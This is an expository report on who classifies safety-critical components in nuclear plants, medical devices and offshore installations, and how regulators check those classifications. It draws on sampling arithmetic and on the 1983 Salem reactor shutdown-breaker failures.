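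The operator may also sort components into four risk categories, which closely match the American RISC classes. This requires a separate application describing how the operator sorted the components and how reviewers checked the risk model. The two lower categories release components from the requirements attached to their safety class, so the operator needs permission for a change that could save it money. The Official Gazette of the Republic of Slovenia also requires an independent expert assessment of any computer-based system that is part of the reactor's protection. If the assessment does not produce high confidence in the system, the plant must have another way to achieve the same protection.

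Requiring the use of outside experts helps only if those experts are independent, and independent experts can be hard to find in a small country. Slovakia's regulator told the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency that few Slovak organisations have the relevant skills. The regulator therefore has to make sure that the organisation advising it does not also work for the plant.

Finland's law is less explicit. Its Nuclear Energy Decree requires an applicant for a construction licence to send the regulator, STUK, "a proposal for a classification document", and an applicant for an operating licence to send the classification document itself. STUK must review these documents in its opinion to the licensing authority and attach the opinion of a standing advisory committee. The provisions do not mention a separate approval of the classification, but STUK has given one in practice. In 2015, when it reviewed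 the company Posiva's plans for a spent fuel disposal facility, STUK accepted the proposed classification document along with the safety analysis and the risk assessment.

Finland therefore belongs with Slovenia in practice, and its operators have found the system burdensome. *KELPO* (Palo, Tuominen and colleagues, 2019), a report written mostly by staff of the nuclear companies Fennovoima, TVO and Fortum, complained of heavy licensing and qualification procedures and of suppliers losing interest. This is only weak evidence against approving classifications, because the complaint covers the whole process of proving that equipment is suitable and comes from the companies that pay for it.

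The Finnish government has since proposed to loosen the system. On March 12, 2026, it sent parliament a bill for a new Nuclear Energy Act, partly to reduce needlessly detailed technical regulation, according to Verkkouutiset's *Ydinräjähdekielto säilyy ennallaan uuden ydinenergialain esityksessä* (2026). Approval, licensing and reporting would become more flexible, as World Nuclear News' *Finland looks to reform nuclear energy legislation* explains. STUK plans to bring in 25 new regulations with the act at the start of 2027. Its press release on the drafts, *Säteilyturvakeskuksen määräyksiä lausuntopalvelu.fi:ssä* (2026), lists among the agency's main aims directing supervision to where the risks are and putting more emphasis on operators' responsibility. Finland appears to be moving some way towards the British arrangement.

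### The regulator classifies by rule

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) classifies medical devices itself, under a 1976 law. It assigns each type of device to a class according to how much control is needed to give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. For Class I devices, general controls such as registration, labelling and manufacturing rules are enough. Class II devices also need special controls, such as specified tests or performance standards. Class III devices support life or could cause serious harm, and the other controls cannot give enough assurance about them. Their manufacturers generally need premarket approval, based on scientific evidence about the particular device.

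The FDA has classified about 1,700 types of device in 16 medical specialties. For the original classifications, a panel of outside experts recommended a class, and the FDA published a proposal, took comments and issued a regulation. A manufacturer looks up the type that fits its product and follows the requirements for that type's class.

Manufacturers still have some influence, because they have to argue that a product belongs to a type. For many Class II devices, this means showing the FDA that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. A product with no such equivalent goes into Class III automatically, however small its risk. The manufacturer can then use a "De Novo" request to ask the FDA to put the product in Class I or II. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new type that competitors can rely on for their own products.

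When the regulator gets a class wrong, the error affects every product of that type. The FDA originally treated surgical mesh for repairing pelvic organ prolapse through the vagina as Class II, so companies could sell it by showing that it was equivalent to earlier mesh. In September 2011, after many reports of serious complications, an expert panel advised moving it to Class III, which the FDA did in January 2016. In April 2019 the FDA ordered the remaining manufacturers to stop selling the mesh because they had not shown reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. The reclassification took more than four years after the panel's advice, even though nobody with a commercial interest had the power to decide.

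The FDA's classes also apply to whole devices. Under IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, the manufacturer assigns the software inside a device to Class A, B or C, according to the injury a failure could contribute to. So even where the state classifies the product, the company often decides how important the product's internal parts are.

### The manufacturer applies the law and an authority settles disputes

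In the EU, manufacturers classify their own medical devices by applying 22 rules in an annex to the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. The classes, from lowest to highest risk, are I, IIa, IIb and III. The rules are based on factors such as how long a device stays in the body, whether it is implanted and whether it delivers energy or medicine. If several rules apply, the manufacturer must use the strictest one.

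Some of these questions have factual answers, such as whether a device is meant to stay in the body for more than 30 days, but others call for a forecast. Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment is normally in Class IIa. It moves to IIb if the resulting decisions could seriously worsen someone's health or lead to surgery, and to III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. A company selling a program that helps doctors spot strokes on brain scans might argue for Class IIb because a radiologist also looks at every scan, while a reviewer might argue for Class III because a missed stroke can kill.

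For devices above Class I, the reviewer is a notified body, which the manufacturer chooses and pays. If the two disagree about the class, the national authority of the country where the manufacturer is registered decides under Article 51 of the regulation. If the notified body is in another country, that authority must first consult the authority that designated the body, which makes it harder to favour a local company unnoticed. The deciding authority must also report its decision to the European Commission and to a group that represents all the national authorities.

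A manufacturer that expects an unfavourable answer might try another notified body. The regulation therefore prohibits manufacturers from applying to more than one body at once for the same assessment, and requires them to disclose any earlier application that they withdrew or that another body refused.

The Commission can also classify a whole group of products, either at a member state's request or, for questions about how the rules apply, on its own initiative. In 2022 it moved brain stimulators sold for non-medical purposes into Class III. These devices send electric currents or magnetic fields through the skull, but the ordinary rules would have left them in Class I because the stricter rules applied only to such equipment with a medical purpose.

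The weak point is the boundary of Class I. Most Class I devices need no notified body, apart from those that are sterile, have a measuring function or are reusable surgical instruments. If a manufacturer wrongly puts a device in Class I, usually no notified body is involved, so the dispute procedure never starts. The error may last until a national authority notices it after the product is on sale. The EU's AI Act also relies on the provider's own classification in some cases.

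### An independent verifier reviews the operator's list

Britain's offshore oil and gas industry classifies individual parts of an installation. In 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended that every operator prepare a safety case for its installation. At the time, outside organisations certified installations as fit under detailed government rules. In the 1990s Britain replaced those certificates with independent verification of the parts most important to safety.

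The operator must keep a record of "safety-critical elements", which are parts whose failure could cause or substantially contribute to a major accident, or whose purpose is to prevent one or limit its effects. Typical examples are gas detectors, fire pumps and the valves that isolate a pipeline in an emergency. The definition explicitly includes computer programs. Since 2015 operators have also had to list the parts that are critical to preventing major environmental damage. The law does not grade parts by how critical they are.

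The operator must invite an independent and competent person to comment on the record. The operator then consults that person on a verification scheme, or has them draw it up, to check that the listed elements are suitable and remain in good condition. The comment matters because these later checks cover only what is on the record. For example, a verifier who sees that the operator has left out the software controlling the fire pumps can point this out before the software goes uninspected for years.

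The verifier cannot veto the operator's list, but an operator that leaves the list unchanged must record the verifier's reservations. The EU's 2013 directive on offshore safety, which Britain implemented in its own regulations, also requires operators to respond to the verifier's advice and take appropriate action. The regulator must accept the safety case before the installation can operate, and its inspectors can see from the recorded reservations where an informed outsider disagreed with the operator.

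The verifier is often a specialist engineering company, but the law does not require a separate firm. Verifiers must not have been responsible for what they examine, and must be sufficiently independent of the managers who were, so an employee from another part of the company could in principle qualify. Such an employee probably has more of the relevant technical knowledge than an outsider, but may find it harder to record a reservation that delays a project.

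### Knowledge and staff

The best reason to let the operator classify components is that it knows the design. Whoever classifies them has to know that a pump depends on a particular cooling fan, or that two apparently separate systems share a power supply. The operator or its supplier has the drawings, the accident analysis and the people who made the design choices.

The amount of work is another reason for the operator, rather than the regulator, to classify the components. If a regulator spent only 15 minutes on each of the roughly 44,000 components in South Texas's safety systems, it would need 11,000 hours, or more than six years of one person's work. That is about twice the largest effort any regulator reported to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency for reviewing a classification. Fifteen minutes is also hardly enough to trace what a component does in every accident.

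An operator also learns from classifying its own components. Lord Cullen saw the safety case as primarily a way for a company to assure itself that its operations were safe. Engineers who work out why a valve is critical are more likely to notice when a modification changes the answer. If the state supplies the list of critical components, they may only check that they have followed it.

But an operator that bought its plant from a vendor may have little more than the vendor's list and may not know the reasons behind it. A regulator sees many plants or products, so it can notice when one company has left out something that all the others include. The FDA's system benefits from this because each classification covers products from many companies. It works less well for devices with no equivalent, so the law needs a default class for them.

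A regulator can use outside experts or employ its own. Slovenia expected outside experts to spend more time than its own staff reviewing a reactor's classification. Japan instead merged its technical support organisation into the regulator in 2014. Outside experts allow a small authority to handle an occasional large application, but the authority still needs to know enough to recognise a poor report.

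### Incentives and liability

The main argument against letting the operator classify components is that the operator saves money when a component's class is too low. Even honest engineers may choose the lower class in doubtful cases if their managers notice every added cost and no one notices a slightly smaller safety margin.

Liability gives the operator a reason not to classify components too low. The main international conventions make the operator of a nuclear plant liable for damage to the public even if it was not at fault, and a serious accident would probably destroy the plant as well. But the conventions allow countries to cap the amount, and accidents are rare enough that the managers who approved a low class may have left long before one happens. Liability therefore gives a company a strong reason to avoid disasters in general, but has less influence on how it classifies one valve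 among thousands.

The South Texas reclassification supports both sides. The operator disclosed the 372 components that needed upgrading, but as part of a project meant to relax the requirements on far more, and it needed the NRC's consent. This is decent evidence that an operator will disclose inconvenient results when a regulator is watching and the operator benefits overall, but it doesn't show what an operator would do without those conditions.

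Regulators also have an incentive, which is to classify components too high. The public may blame an agency for an accident involving a component classified too low, but is unlikely to notice the effects of classifying thousands too high. A regulator that assigned every class itself would probably err on the high side, which in medicine could keep a useful device off the market.

An independent verifier does not share directly in the savings from a low safety class, but usually depends on the operator for the contract. A verifier who objects often may worry about losing the next contract. Rules on qualifications and disclosure reduce this problem, and so does a record of objections that the regulator can read. In US aviation, the regulator even lets some of the manufacturer's own employees carry out checks on its behalf.

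### Does approval shift responsibility to the state?

Operators sometimes have a reason to welcome a regulator's approval, because they can point to it if something goes wrong. The EU's nuclear safety directive, as amended in 2014, is meant to prevent this by giving the licence holder prime responsibility, which it cannot delegate. An operator therefore remains responsible for a misclassified component even after the regulator has approved the list.

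In American law, by contrast, approval can protect the manufacturer of a medical device from liability. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued the manufacturer after a balloon catheter burst in his artery during surgery. The Supreme Court held that the FDA's premarket approval barred most state-law claims that the device was unsafe, though patients could still sue for breaches of the federal requirements. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the court had allowed such claims over a pacemaker part that the FDA had cleared as equivalent to an older product. A device's class usually determines which of these routes it takes, so the class also affects whether an injured patient can win compensation.

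Approval does not by itself shift legal responsibility. Legislators can keep responsibility with the company, and they should do so expressly if the regulator has only sampled the classification. The practical effects of approval are harder to prevent by law. An agency that approved a class may hesitate to admit that it was wrong, and the operator's engineers may stop questioning a class once it has been approved. A regulator that reviews the method and samples the results, as ONR does, is freer to criticise a particular class later.

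### Which conditions favour which arrangement?

Classification by the regulator works well for products that many companies make in similar forms, because the agency can do the analysis once, compare experience across manufacturers and apply the result to all of them. It works poorly for a nuclear plant or an oil platform, where a component's importance depends on what surrounds it.

Self-classification under statutory rules works best when an outsider can check the answers, such as how long an implant stays in the body. It is less reliable when the class depends on a forecast of how people will use a product and how badly it could hurt them. It also needs checks on products in the lowest class, such as random audits, because companies that choose that class often avoid review altogether.

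When there are only a few complex installations and an accident could be very severe, it makes sense for the operator to classify the components and the regulator to approve the whole list. The regulator needs enough staff or outside help to understand what it is approving, and the design should not change too often. When operators modify their systems every few weeks, it is more practical for the regulator to approve the classification method and check a sample of the results. An independent verifier can help in both cases if the country has enough qualified people who do not already work for the operator.

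Regulators can also require approval mainly for downgrades. An operator has little reason to exaggerate a component's importance, so a proposal to raise its class needs less scrutiny than one to lower it. Several nuclear regimes partly follow this approach. Slovenia and the United States require an application before an operator can use risk calculations to relax requirements, and Finland generally allows such calculations to raise a component's class but not to lower it. Focusing on downgrades keeps the regulator's workload manageable, but it does not help with components the operator never listed.

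## How does a regulator check a classification it did not make?

A regulator that leaves classification to the operator usually receives a description of the method and a table of results. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's survey of nine regulators, the table typically lists each component's safety class, earthquake class and quality group, which determines the engineering code for parts that hold pressure.

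American applicants typically leave the safety function of each component out of the table, so a reviewer sees the class without the reason for it. The table may also cover only part of the plant. The *Design Control Document/Tier 2* for the ABWR, a type of boiling-water reactor, gives safety classes for "principal" structures, systems and components, but the complete equipment list is much longer, and a single system can contain components of several classes. Regulators therefore combine several kinds of check, because each misses errors that another can find.

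### Reviewing the method

In a review of the method, the regulator examines whether the operator's rules would produce the right classes if people applied them correctly. This is efficient because correcting one bad rule can correct hundreds of entries.

Canada's regulator expects applicants to explain how they deal with awkward cases, such as a component that two systems share, a burst pipe that could whip round and hit other equipment, or a system whose boundary depends on how the plant is running. Its staff also look for early examples of the rules in use, much as ONR wanted worked examples for the UK EPR. Applying a rule to a specific case can reveal gaps in it, for example when a valve belongs to one system in normal operation and to another in an emergency.

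The method also depends on the list of accidents, and British reviewers have often found that list too short. Jones, Moscrop and colleagues, in *Lessons Learnt from the UK Generic Design Assessment Process*, describe what ONR learned from reviewing foreign reactor designs, including the UK EPR and the Westinghouse AP1000. A list built from the most extreme failure of each plant system tended not to be comprehensive enough for Britain. Designers often left out:

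- shared-cause failures of support systems, such as electricity, ventilation or cooling water;
- faults that begin while the reactor is shut down or at part power;
- faults in the spent fuel pond or during fuel handling;
- false commands from control software, including the software of the main protection system.

An omission like this can make the classification wrong even when every engineer follows the rules. If loss of ventilation is not on the list, nobody may identify "keep the electrical rooms cool" as a safety function, and the fans may get no class.

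ONR's reviews led to changes in the designs. Britain expects designers to show that the plant has a second, different way of performing each major safety function, so designers upgraded some back-up systems to Class 2 and added a hard-wired protection system in case the computer-based one failed. Jones and his co-authors work for ONR and were describing its process, but these physical changes are good evidence that the reviews found real problems.

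A review of the method cannot show that people had the right facts when they applied it. A designer who does not know that a pump's bearings need cooling water from another system will put that system in too low a class, even with an excellent procedure.

### Comparing the results with a reference table

A reviewer can also compare the operator's classes with published ones. The main American reference for equipment that holds fluids is the NRC's *Quality Group Classifications and Standards for Water-, Steam-, and Radioactive-Waste-Containing Components* (2021), known as Regulatory Guide 1.26. Its classification scheme dates from the early 1970s and sorts components into four groups by the function of the system they belong to. Group A covers most of the boundary around the reactor's pressurised cooling water. Group B includes systems for emergency cooling, shutdown and removing residual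 heat, and Groups C and D cover less important systems. A Group A pump must meet the strictest class of the American nuclear engineering code, while a Group D pump can be built to its manufacturer's standards.

The NRC's *System Quality Group Classification* (2015) tells its staff how to use these groups. It is a draft of section 3.2.2 of the Standard Review Plan, the manual for reviewing reactor applications, and the NRC issued the final version in 2016. Staff first compare the applicant's criteria with the regulations and the guide. They then look for missing fluid systems and check the classes of selected major components.

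To help reviewers, the plan lists the fluid systems that earlier applications contained, with 31 entries for pressurised-water reactors. The entries range from the reactor coolant system to the fuel supply for emergency diesel generators, and include relief valves and block valves like those involved at Three Mile Island. If an applicant's table lacks one of these systems, the reviewer can ask why.

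Where the table does not make boundaries clear, reviewers can check the drawings at the points where a pipe passes from one group to another. The boundary should come just after a valve that is normally closed, or that can close automatically when the plant needs the safety function. The valve itself belongs in the higher group, as in the IAEA's method. Reviewers can easily see on a drawing that a valve is missing, which is almost impossible to tell from a table.

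The section covers only parts that hold pressure, and their supports. Its reviewer considers a pump's casing but leaves the motor to colleagues, along with electrical and instrument systems. Other staff judge whether the applicant's quality assurance list is complete when they review the quality assurance programme. The division makes sense, since few people can judge both a weld and a control circuit. But it means that several people have to notice and report any mismatch between their parts of the same pump.

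Regulatory Guide 1.26 also has gaps. It does not assign groups to compressed air, emergency diesel generators, ventilation or fuel handling, and instead tells designers to take its existing groups into account. The review plan fills some of these gaps. In 2016 the NRC Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards recommended adding basic principles for assigning components to groups. The guide's 2021 edition kept the existing method because it was well established, and added an appendix on alternative classification systems. A reviewer can quickly apply a table of assigned groups to a familiar design, but needs the principles behind the assignments to review an unfamiliar one.

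### Recalculation and the time it takes

In a confirmatory analysis, the regulator does its own calculation or test to check the operator's. Six of the nine regulators told the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency that they perform confirmatory analyses when they review a classification, but they meant very different things by the term.

| Country | Confirmatory analysis? | What the regulator described | Effort on classification |
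|---|---|---|---|
| **Britain** | Yes | Repeating a few radiation-shielding calculations | About 5,440 hours, including human-factors work on other topics |
| **United States** | Yes | Auditing whether design specifications match the classes in the safety report | 1,400 hours |
| **Canada** | Yes | Assessing whether the design follows the classification method | 135 working days |
| **Slovenia** | No | Reviewing the application and an outside expert's evaluation | 800 hours (estimate) |
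| **Finland** | No | Comparing the classes with national guides | 40 working days |
| **Korea** | No | Reviewing the safety report against national guidelines | 300 hours |
| **France** | Yes | Inspecting design specifications, if it chooses to | No figure in hours; one year for Flamanville 3 |
| **Japan** | Yes | Cross-checking the applicant's analysis where needed | No figure |
| **Slovakia** | Yes | No details | No figure; the law sets time limits |

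Only Britain and Japan clearly described repeating an applicant's analysis. In Britain, a contractor repeated a few of EDF and AREVA's shielding calculations and found the results reproducible. This is useful evidence about the shielding, but not about whether the designers put it in the right class. The American and French checks compare documents, which can reveal that a manufacturer is working from a specification with the wrong class, but not whether the class in the safety report is correct.

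A regulator could test a component's class by assuming that the component fails, modelling the accident and comparing the outcome with the safety limits. Doing this for every component would be impractical. ONR says it may run its own analysis when an operator's scheme or results differ markedly from what it expects. That is a sensible use of specialists' time, but a wrong class that looks normal would not trigger an analysis. The regulator also needs independent inputs, because if it uses the operator's list of accidents, its calculation will omit any accidents the operator missed.

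The figures for effort are hard to compare. The British total includes 100 person-weeks of human-factors work that covers every topic in the survey. Without that work, the total falls to about 1,440 hours, close to the American figure. Finland's 40 days are about 320 hours, close to Korea's 300. The French regulator said that the effort depends strongly on how new the design is.

Korea's reviewers concentrate on changes from previously approved plants, new technical criteria and features that no earlier plant had. This may partly explain why they spent so few hours on classification. They spent 2,400 hours on protection against burst pipes, twice as many as the Americans, so their short review of classification does not mean that they reviewed the whole design lightly.

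More hours don't necessarily mean a better check either. The survey did not cover how many classes the regulators changed, so it cannot show which approach finds the most errors. But none of the reported totals would be enough time to check every component carefully.

### Approving the process once

The NRC relies especially heavily on its review of the method under section 50.69, where it approves the operator's classification process rather than each classification. *10 CFR 50.69 Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems, and Components*, an early draft of the NRC's Inspection Procedure 37060, calls this a "one-time process approval". The approval covers any system in the plant, whenever the operator classifies it, and the operator needs no further review as long as its process stays within the limits of the NRC's safety evaluation.

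Inspectors later check whether the operator is following the process. Under the draft, they start with the plant's written procedures, which should reflect the rule's requirements, such as the expert panel and the regular updates. The procedures should also require the operator to record the reasons for a class before ending any special treatment.

The inspectors then choose between one and five systems that the operator has already classified. Within those systems, they examine the reasons behind the classes of several components, particularly those in RISC-3, where the operator can relax most special treatment. They verify that:

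- the operator considered both what a component does and what it has to withstand, since a valve that never needs to move may still have to hold pressure;
- the classification took account of accidents that the risk model leaves out;
- the risk model still matches the plant and the way people operate it;
- the plant keeps its independent layers of protection, especially the containment building, after components move to RISC-3.

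If an inspector has a concern about a class and cannot resolve it during the inspection, it goes to NRC headquarters.

When a regulator approves a process in advance, it can leave requirements unsettled, as comments in the margins of the draft show. Under the draft, inspectors would confirm that the operator was applying the relevant codes and standards, or could otherwise show that it met the acceptance criteria in its safety analysis. A commenter objected that the rule required neither. Whoever was right, an inspector has little power to insist on anything outside the rule and the approved process. The regulator therefore needs to settle ambiguous points before approving the process, while the operator still needs its consent.

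The NRC has since revised the procedure, so details such as the number of systems may have changed. The NRC's *Change Notice 21-038* (2021) records a complete rewrite that drew on lessons from a working group. The NRC's index dates the current issue to October 18, 2022.

If an operator has classified 30 systems and handled one badly, inspectors who choose five at random will miss that one five times out of six. They are more likely to detect a mistake that the panel repeats, because it should appear in almost any system they choose.

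### What a clean sample shows

Random samples of individual entries have the same weakness. Suppose an equipment list has 10,000 entries, 20 of which are wrong, and an inspector picks 300 at random and judges every one correctly. Each pick has a 99.8 percent chance of being a correct entry, so the chance that the inspector finds no errors is about 0.998³⁰⁰, or 55 percent.

A sample with no errors sets a rough upper limit on the error rate of the whole list. If 1 percent of the entries were wrong, a sample of 300 would contain no errors only about 5 percent of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The inspector can therefore be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1 percent, though on this list that could still leave almost 100 entries wrong.

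The inspector would need to check about 1,400 entries to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 20 errors. At 15 minutes each, that would take 350 hours, more than Korea's regulator spent on its entire review of classification. If the list contained only one error, a sample of 300 would have a 3 percent chance of including it.

These figures also hold only if the inspector recognises every error. A wrong entry may look reasonable to an inspector who does not know how the component behaves in a particular accident. If the inspector notices only half of the wrong entries in the sample, the chance of finding no errors rises from 55 to about 74 percent.

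Regulators usually choose what to examine. According to Jones and colleagues, ONR's enforcement principles require it to target its interventions and keep them proportionate to the risk. American reviewers consider whether an item has special safety significance and how closely the application resembles ones they have recently reviewed. The NRC's *Seismic Classification* (2016), the part of its review plan that covers earthquakes, also has staff spot-check how applicants have applied their criteria.

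An inspector is much more likely to find errors by checking the entries most likely to be wrong. Suppose that 15 of the 20 errors are among 1,000 components that the operator recently moved to a lower class. An inspector who takes all 300 picks from that group has a less than 1 percent chance of missing every error. But a clean result is almost no evidence about the other 9,000 entries, and an operator that can predict the inspector's choices might prepare those entries more carefully than the rest. It is probably best to spend most of the effort on the entries most likely to be wrong and some of it on a random selection.

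Finding one error is often more useful than the error rate suggests, because the cause of one mistake tends to affect other classifications too. If an engineer misunderstood the rule for components that two systems share, the inspector can ask the operator to review every shared component.

### Finding what is not on the list

An inspector who checks the entries on a list, even all 10,000 of them, will not find a component that nobody entered. This kind of omission happened at the Salem plant in New Jersey, where the circuit breakers that shut down the reactor were missing from the list.

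The inspector has to check both from the list to the plant and from the plant to the list. In the first check, the inspector picks an entry on the list, examines the reasons for its class and confirms that the component in the plant matches the record. In the second, the inspector picks a component from the plant or its drawings and looks for it on the list. Auditors check a warehouse the same way, going from the ledger to the shelves to see whether the recorded goods exist, and from the shelves to the ledger to see whether the record is complete.

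The same sampling arithmetic applies when an inspector picks components from the drawings and looks for them on the list. If the inspector picks 300 at random and finds them all, the list is probably missing less than 1 percent of the components in the drawings. This check cannot detect components missing from both the drawings and the list.

Drawings are a good place to start because they show how components connect, and the draft of Inspection Procedure 37060 uses them this way. When an operator classifies a system, the NRC expects the operator to consider all its components, for example everything on the piping or electrical diagram. This should catch a forgotten valve in a system the operator is working on, but not a system the operator never considered. A piping diagram also may not show the fan that cools the pump room.

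A walk through the plant can reveal equipment that differs from the drawings or does not appear on them, and it shows which items stand close together. The NRC's guidance on earthquakes covers components that do not have to work after an earthquake but could disable vital equipment, or injure people in the control room, if they failed. For example, an engineer working through a list of functions would have no reason to include a heavy storage rack, which has no safety function, but someone who sees it beside a vital control cabinet might. A walk will not reveal the logic inside a controller, its software version or an error in a written procedure.

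An inspector can find software and procedures more easily by starting from a safety function. The inspector might choose the removal of heat from the reactor after a loss of outside power, then trace everything this function depends on. That includes the pump, its motor, the diesel generator and its fuel and cooling, the program that sends the starting signal, and the instructions staff would follow if the program failed. The inspector then checks whether each of these is on the list. This takes longer than picking entries at random, and few inspectors could do it for more than a handful of functions. But it relies less on the operator's records than the other checks do, and it can find components missing from both the list and the drawings.

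Even this check depends on the list of accidents, because nobody will trace a function that no analysed accident requires. Regulators therefore have good reason to review that list before they look at any component, as ONR does.

### When an old list is wrong

Comparison with earlier designs saves time and provides useful evidence, because other reviewers have usually studied the older design and years of operation may have exposed its weak points. But if the designer of a new plant copied the classes from an old one, a match between them is not independent evidence that the classes are right, because the new plant would repeat any error in the old classification.

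American and Korean practice both carry this risk. The systems named in the American review plan come from earlier applications, and plants built to a certified design inherit most of its classification. Korean reviewers focus on changes, so they look less closely at whatever stays the same. Several vendors can also make the same omission. ONR found that designers often left out similar kinds of faults, so a reviewer who compared one vendor's list of accidents with another's might have been wrongly reassured by their similarity.

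An unchanged component may need a new class when something around it changes. Suppose an older plant had two separate systems for cooling its spent fuel pond, and the new design has only one. The remaining system's pump is the same model in the same place, so a review of changed parts could miss it, even though it is now the only way to cool the fuel. Reviewers who concentrate on changes therefore need to trace how each change affects the components that stayed the same.

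The NRC warns its staff that a system in a new application may perform a familiar function under an unfamiliar name, and tells them to consider what the system does. A reviewer who matched only names might report a system as missing when it is present, or overlook one that needs a high safety class.

Regulators can reduce the risk of inheriting errors by asking for the reason behind a class as well as the class itself. A reviewer could also classify a few inherited components without looking at their old classes, then compare the results. If they differ, the reviewer has found either an error in the old list or a misunderstanding of the new design.

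Reference lists improve with experience. American reviewers take account of lessons from operating existing plants, and regulators can add an item to the list once it has caused trouble. The lists are therefore most reliable for familiar equipment with a long record of failures. If no earlier plant used a kind of component, the reviewer has no old entry to compare and has to work out its class from what it does and what would happen if it failed.

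## What went wrong when a reactor's shutdown breakers were missing from the list?

Public Service Electric and Gas, which operated the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, had left both of Unit 1's reactor shutdown breakers off the list that maintenance staff used to look up a component's class. In February 1983, both breakers failed twice in three days. *Salem Restart Evaluation* (Dircks, 1983), a report from the NRC's executive director to its commissioners, explains how the omission happened and how the operator and the NRC searched for similar mistakes.

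### Two failures in three days

Electric current held Salem's control rods out of the reactor core. The current passed through the two breakers in series, so opening either one would drop the rods into the core and stop the reaction.

Each breaker had two devices that could open it. In the undervoltage device, an electromagnet held back a spring. When the automatic protection system cut the magnet's current, the spring should have released the breaker's latch. The shunt device received no current in normal operation and released the latch when switched on. The automatic protection system used only the undervoltage device, while the operators' manual switch used both.

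On the evening of February 22, with the reactor at 20 percent power, part of the plant's electrical supply failed. The pump that fed water to the steam generators lost its control power, the water level in one generator fell, and the protection system signalled a shutdown, but neither shutdown breaker opened. The NRC's chairman, Nunzio Palladino, described what happened next in a letter to Senator Joseph Biden that June. A supervisor had noticed the trouble and ordered a manual shutdown, which came 3.6 seconds after the automatic signal, so the staff thought the automatic system had worked. The plant's computer had printed the time of each event, but the staff who reviewed the printout checked only the order, and the plant restarted the next day.

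Just after midnight on February 25, with the reactor at 12 percent power, the water level in a steam generator fell again, and again neither breaker opened. This time the operators took about 25 seconds to shut the reactor down by hand. An NRC team arrived on February 26. Its questions led the utility to recheck the February 22 printout, which showed that the breakers had failed then too. Nobody had repaired them after that first failure, which made a second much more likely than the NRC's staff had assumed. They had been using a rate of about three failures in 100,000 demands for a shutdown system.

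According to Palladino, neither event seriously threatened the public, because the reactor was at low power and the operators acted quickly. If a reactor of this type completely lost its main water supply at full power, operators would have about a minute and a half to shut it down. After that, the pressure could permanently deform valves needed for emergency cooling, unless the operators had at least stopped the turbine in time.

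The undervoltage devices had stuck. The NRC's staff concluded that the main cause was wear, made worse by poor maintenance and a lack of lubrication. Dirt and frequent operation were among the other causes. The operator had done no preventive maintenance on the breakers from their installation in 1976 until January 1983.

Earlier breaker failures had been warnings. At Salem's second reactor, one breaker failed in a test in August 1982, and one failed to open during a real shutdown on January 6, 1983. *Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01*, a later report on the NRC's first warning to other plants, notes that the agency and the manufacturer, Westinghouse, already knew of cases where one breaker of a pair had failed.

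### The January work orders

After the failure on January 6, maintenance staff cleaned, lubricated and adjusted the undervoltage devices on Unit 1's breakers while a Westinghouse representative supervised. The work orders described the job as not safety-related, so the quality assurance department did not review it.

Salem's safety report and Westinghouse's description of the reactor's shutdown system both included the breakers and their undervoltage devices in that system. The operator agreed in a letter of March 1 that they were safety-related. But the people who wrote work orders did not use the safety report to look up a component's class.

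They used the master equipment list, which was meant to include every piece of equipment at the station and mark it as safety-related or not, but the breakers were missing from it. The engineering department had compiled the list from design documents and an older construction-period list, and issued it in July 1981. It was not a controlled document, so nobody had to verify it before it was issued or keep the plant's copies up to date. A separate Q-list named the systems, structures and activities covered by the quality assurance programme.

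Salem's rules required anyone preparing a work order to ask the engineering department for the class of a component that was not on the list. In January nobody asked. Some employees did not know how to use the list, and some still consulted the construction-period list that it had replaced. Nobody else in the maintenance department checked the decision. The quality assurance department did not check the classification of work that other departments had marked as not safety-related, so a component with too low a class also escaped the review that might have corrected it. The EU's rules for Class I medical devices have the same weakness.

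All the other work orders for the breakers were correctly marked as safety-related, evidently because the people who wrote them had asked the engineers or already knew. So a gap in a list can go unnoticed for a long time, until someone with less experience relies on the list.

Buyers made a similar mistake. In June 1981, a month before the list came out, the operator ordered a spare breaker under the wrong class and without the quality requirements for the original. In September 1982 someone changed the order to an even less suitable class. That breaker stayed in storage, but every later order for breaker parts repeated the wrong class from June 1981. During the August 1982 repair at the second reactor, staff may have installed a coil ordered under that class.

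It is hard to know how much the missing entry contributed to the failures. If the breakers had been listed, a quality assurance reviewer might have asked which procedure the January work would follow, and learned that Salem had no maintenance procedure for them. But the reviewer might not have known how to maintain them either. Westinghouse had issued instructions in 1974, after a breaker of the same model malfunctioned at the H. B. Robinson plant, but neither Salem's staff nor the Westinghouse representative knew about them. The neglect had also begun years before the list existed.

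Misclassifying the breakers was probably one of several causes of their failures. According to the NRC's *ACRS Meeting Minutes of the Electrical Systems Subcommittee Meeting* (1983), W. Kennedy of the agency's staff took a similar view, saying that a properly run quality assurance programme would have improved the maintenance and made the failures less likely.

The omission also weakened the protection of having two breakers. Both were missing from the list and had gone without maintenance for the same years, so a fault in one was likely to be present in the other. Fischer later raised the same concern about RISC-3.

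### Was it an isolated mistake?

Before the plant restarted, the operator rechecked all work orders staff had marked as not safety-related since the list came out. For 73 major suppliers, it also reviewed purchases that buyers had first classed as not safety-related or as ordinary catalogue items.

| | Work orders | Purchase orders |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewed** | About 15,670 | 2,707 |
| **Sent to engineers for clarification** | About 4,100 | About 325 |
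| **Deficiency reports written** | 873, later reduced to 689 | 14 |
| **Wrong under the practice at the time** | 35 | No separate count |

The figure of 873 makes the original work look worse than it was, because the operator was applying a new, stricter rule. Under that rule, all work on a safety-related system counted as safety-related, even if the part itself was unimportant. Staff then found documents that justified the class of some orders, which reduced the number of reports to 689. Under the earlier practice, 35 orders had the wrong class and 132 lacked documentation.

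NRC staff selected about 300 of the deficiency reports and work orders, concentrating on emergency cooling, reactor protection, containment and emergency power. Most concerned minor parts. Some work orders, for example, were for control-room chart recorders that belonged to a safety-related console but recorded quantities that other safety-related instruments also measured. Apart from the breakers, the staff found no case in which misclassification had significantly affected safety. They also reviewed all 14 reports on purchases and judged the problems minor. Dircks concluded that the misclassification of the breakers was an isolated incident.

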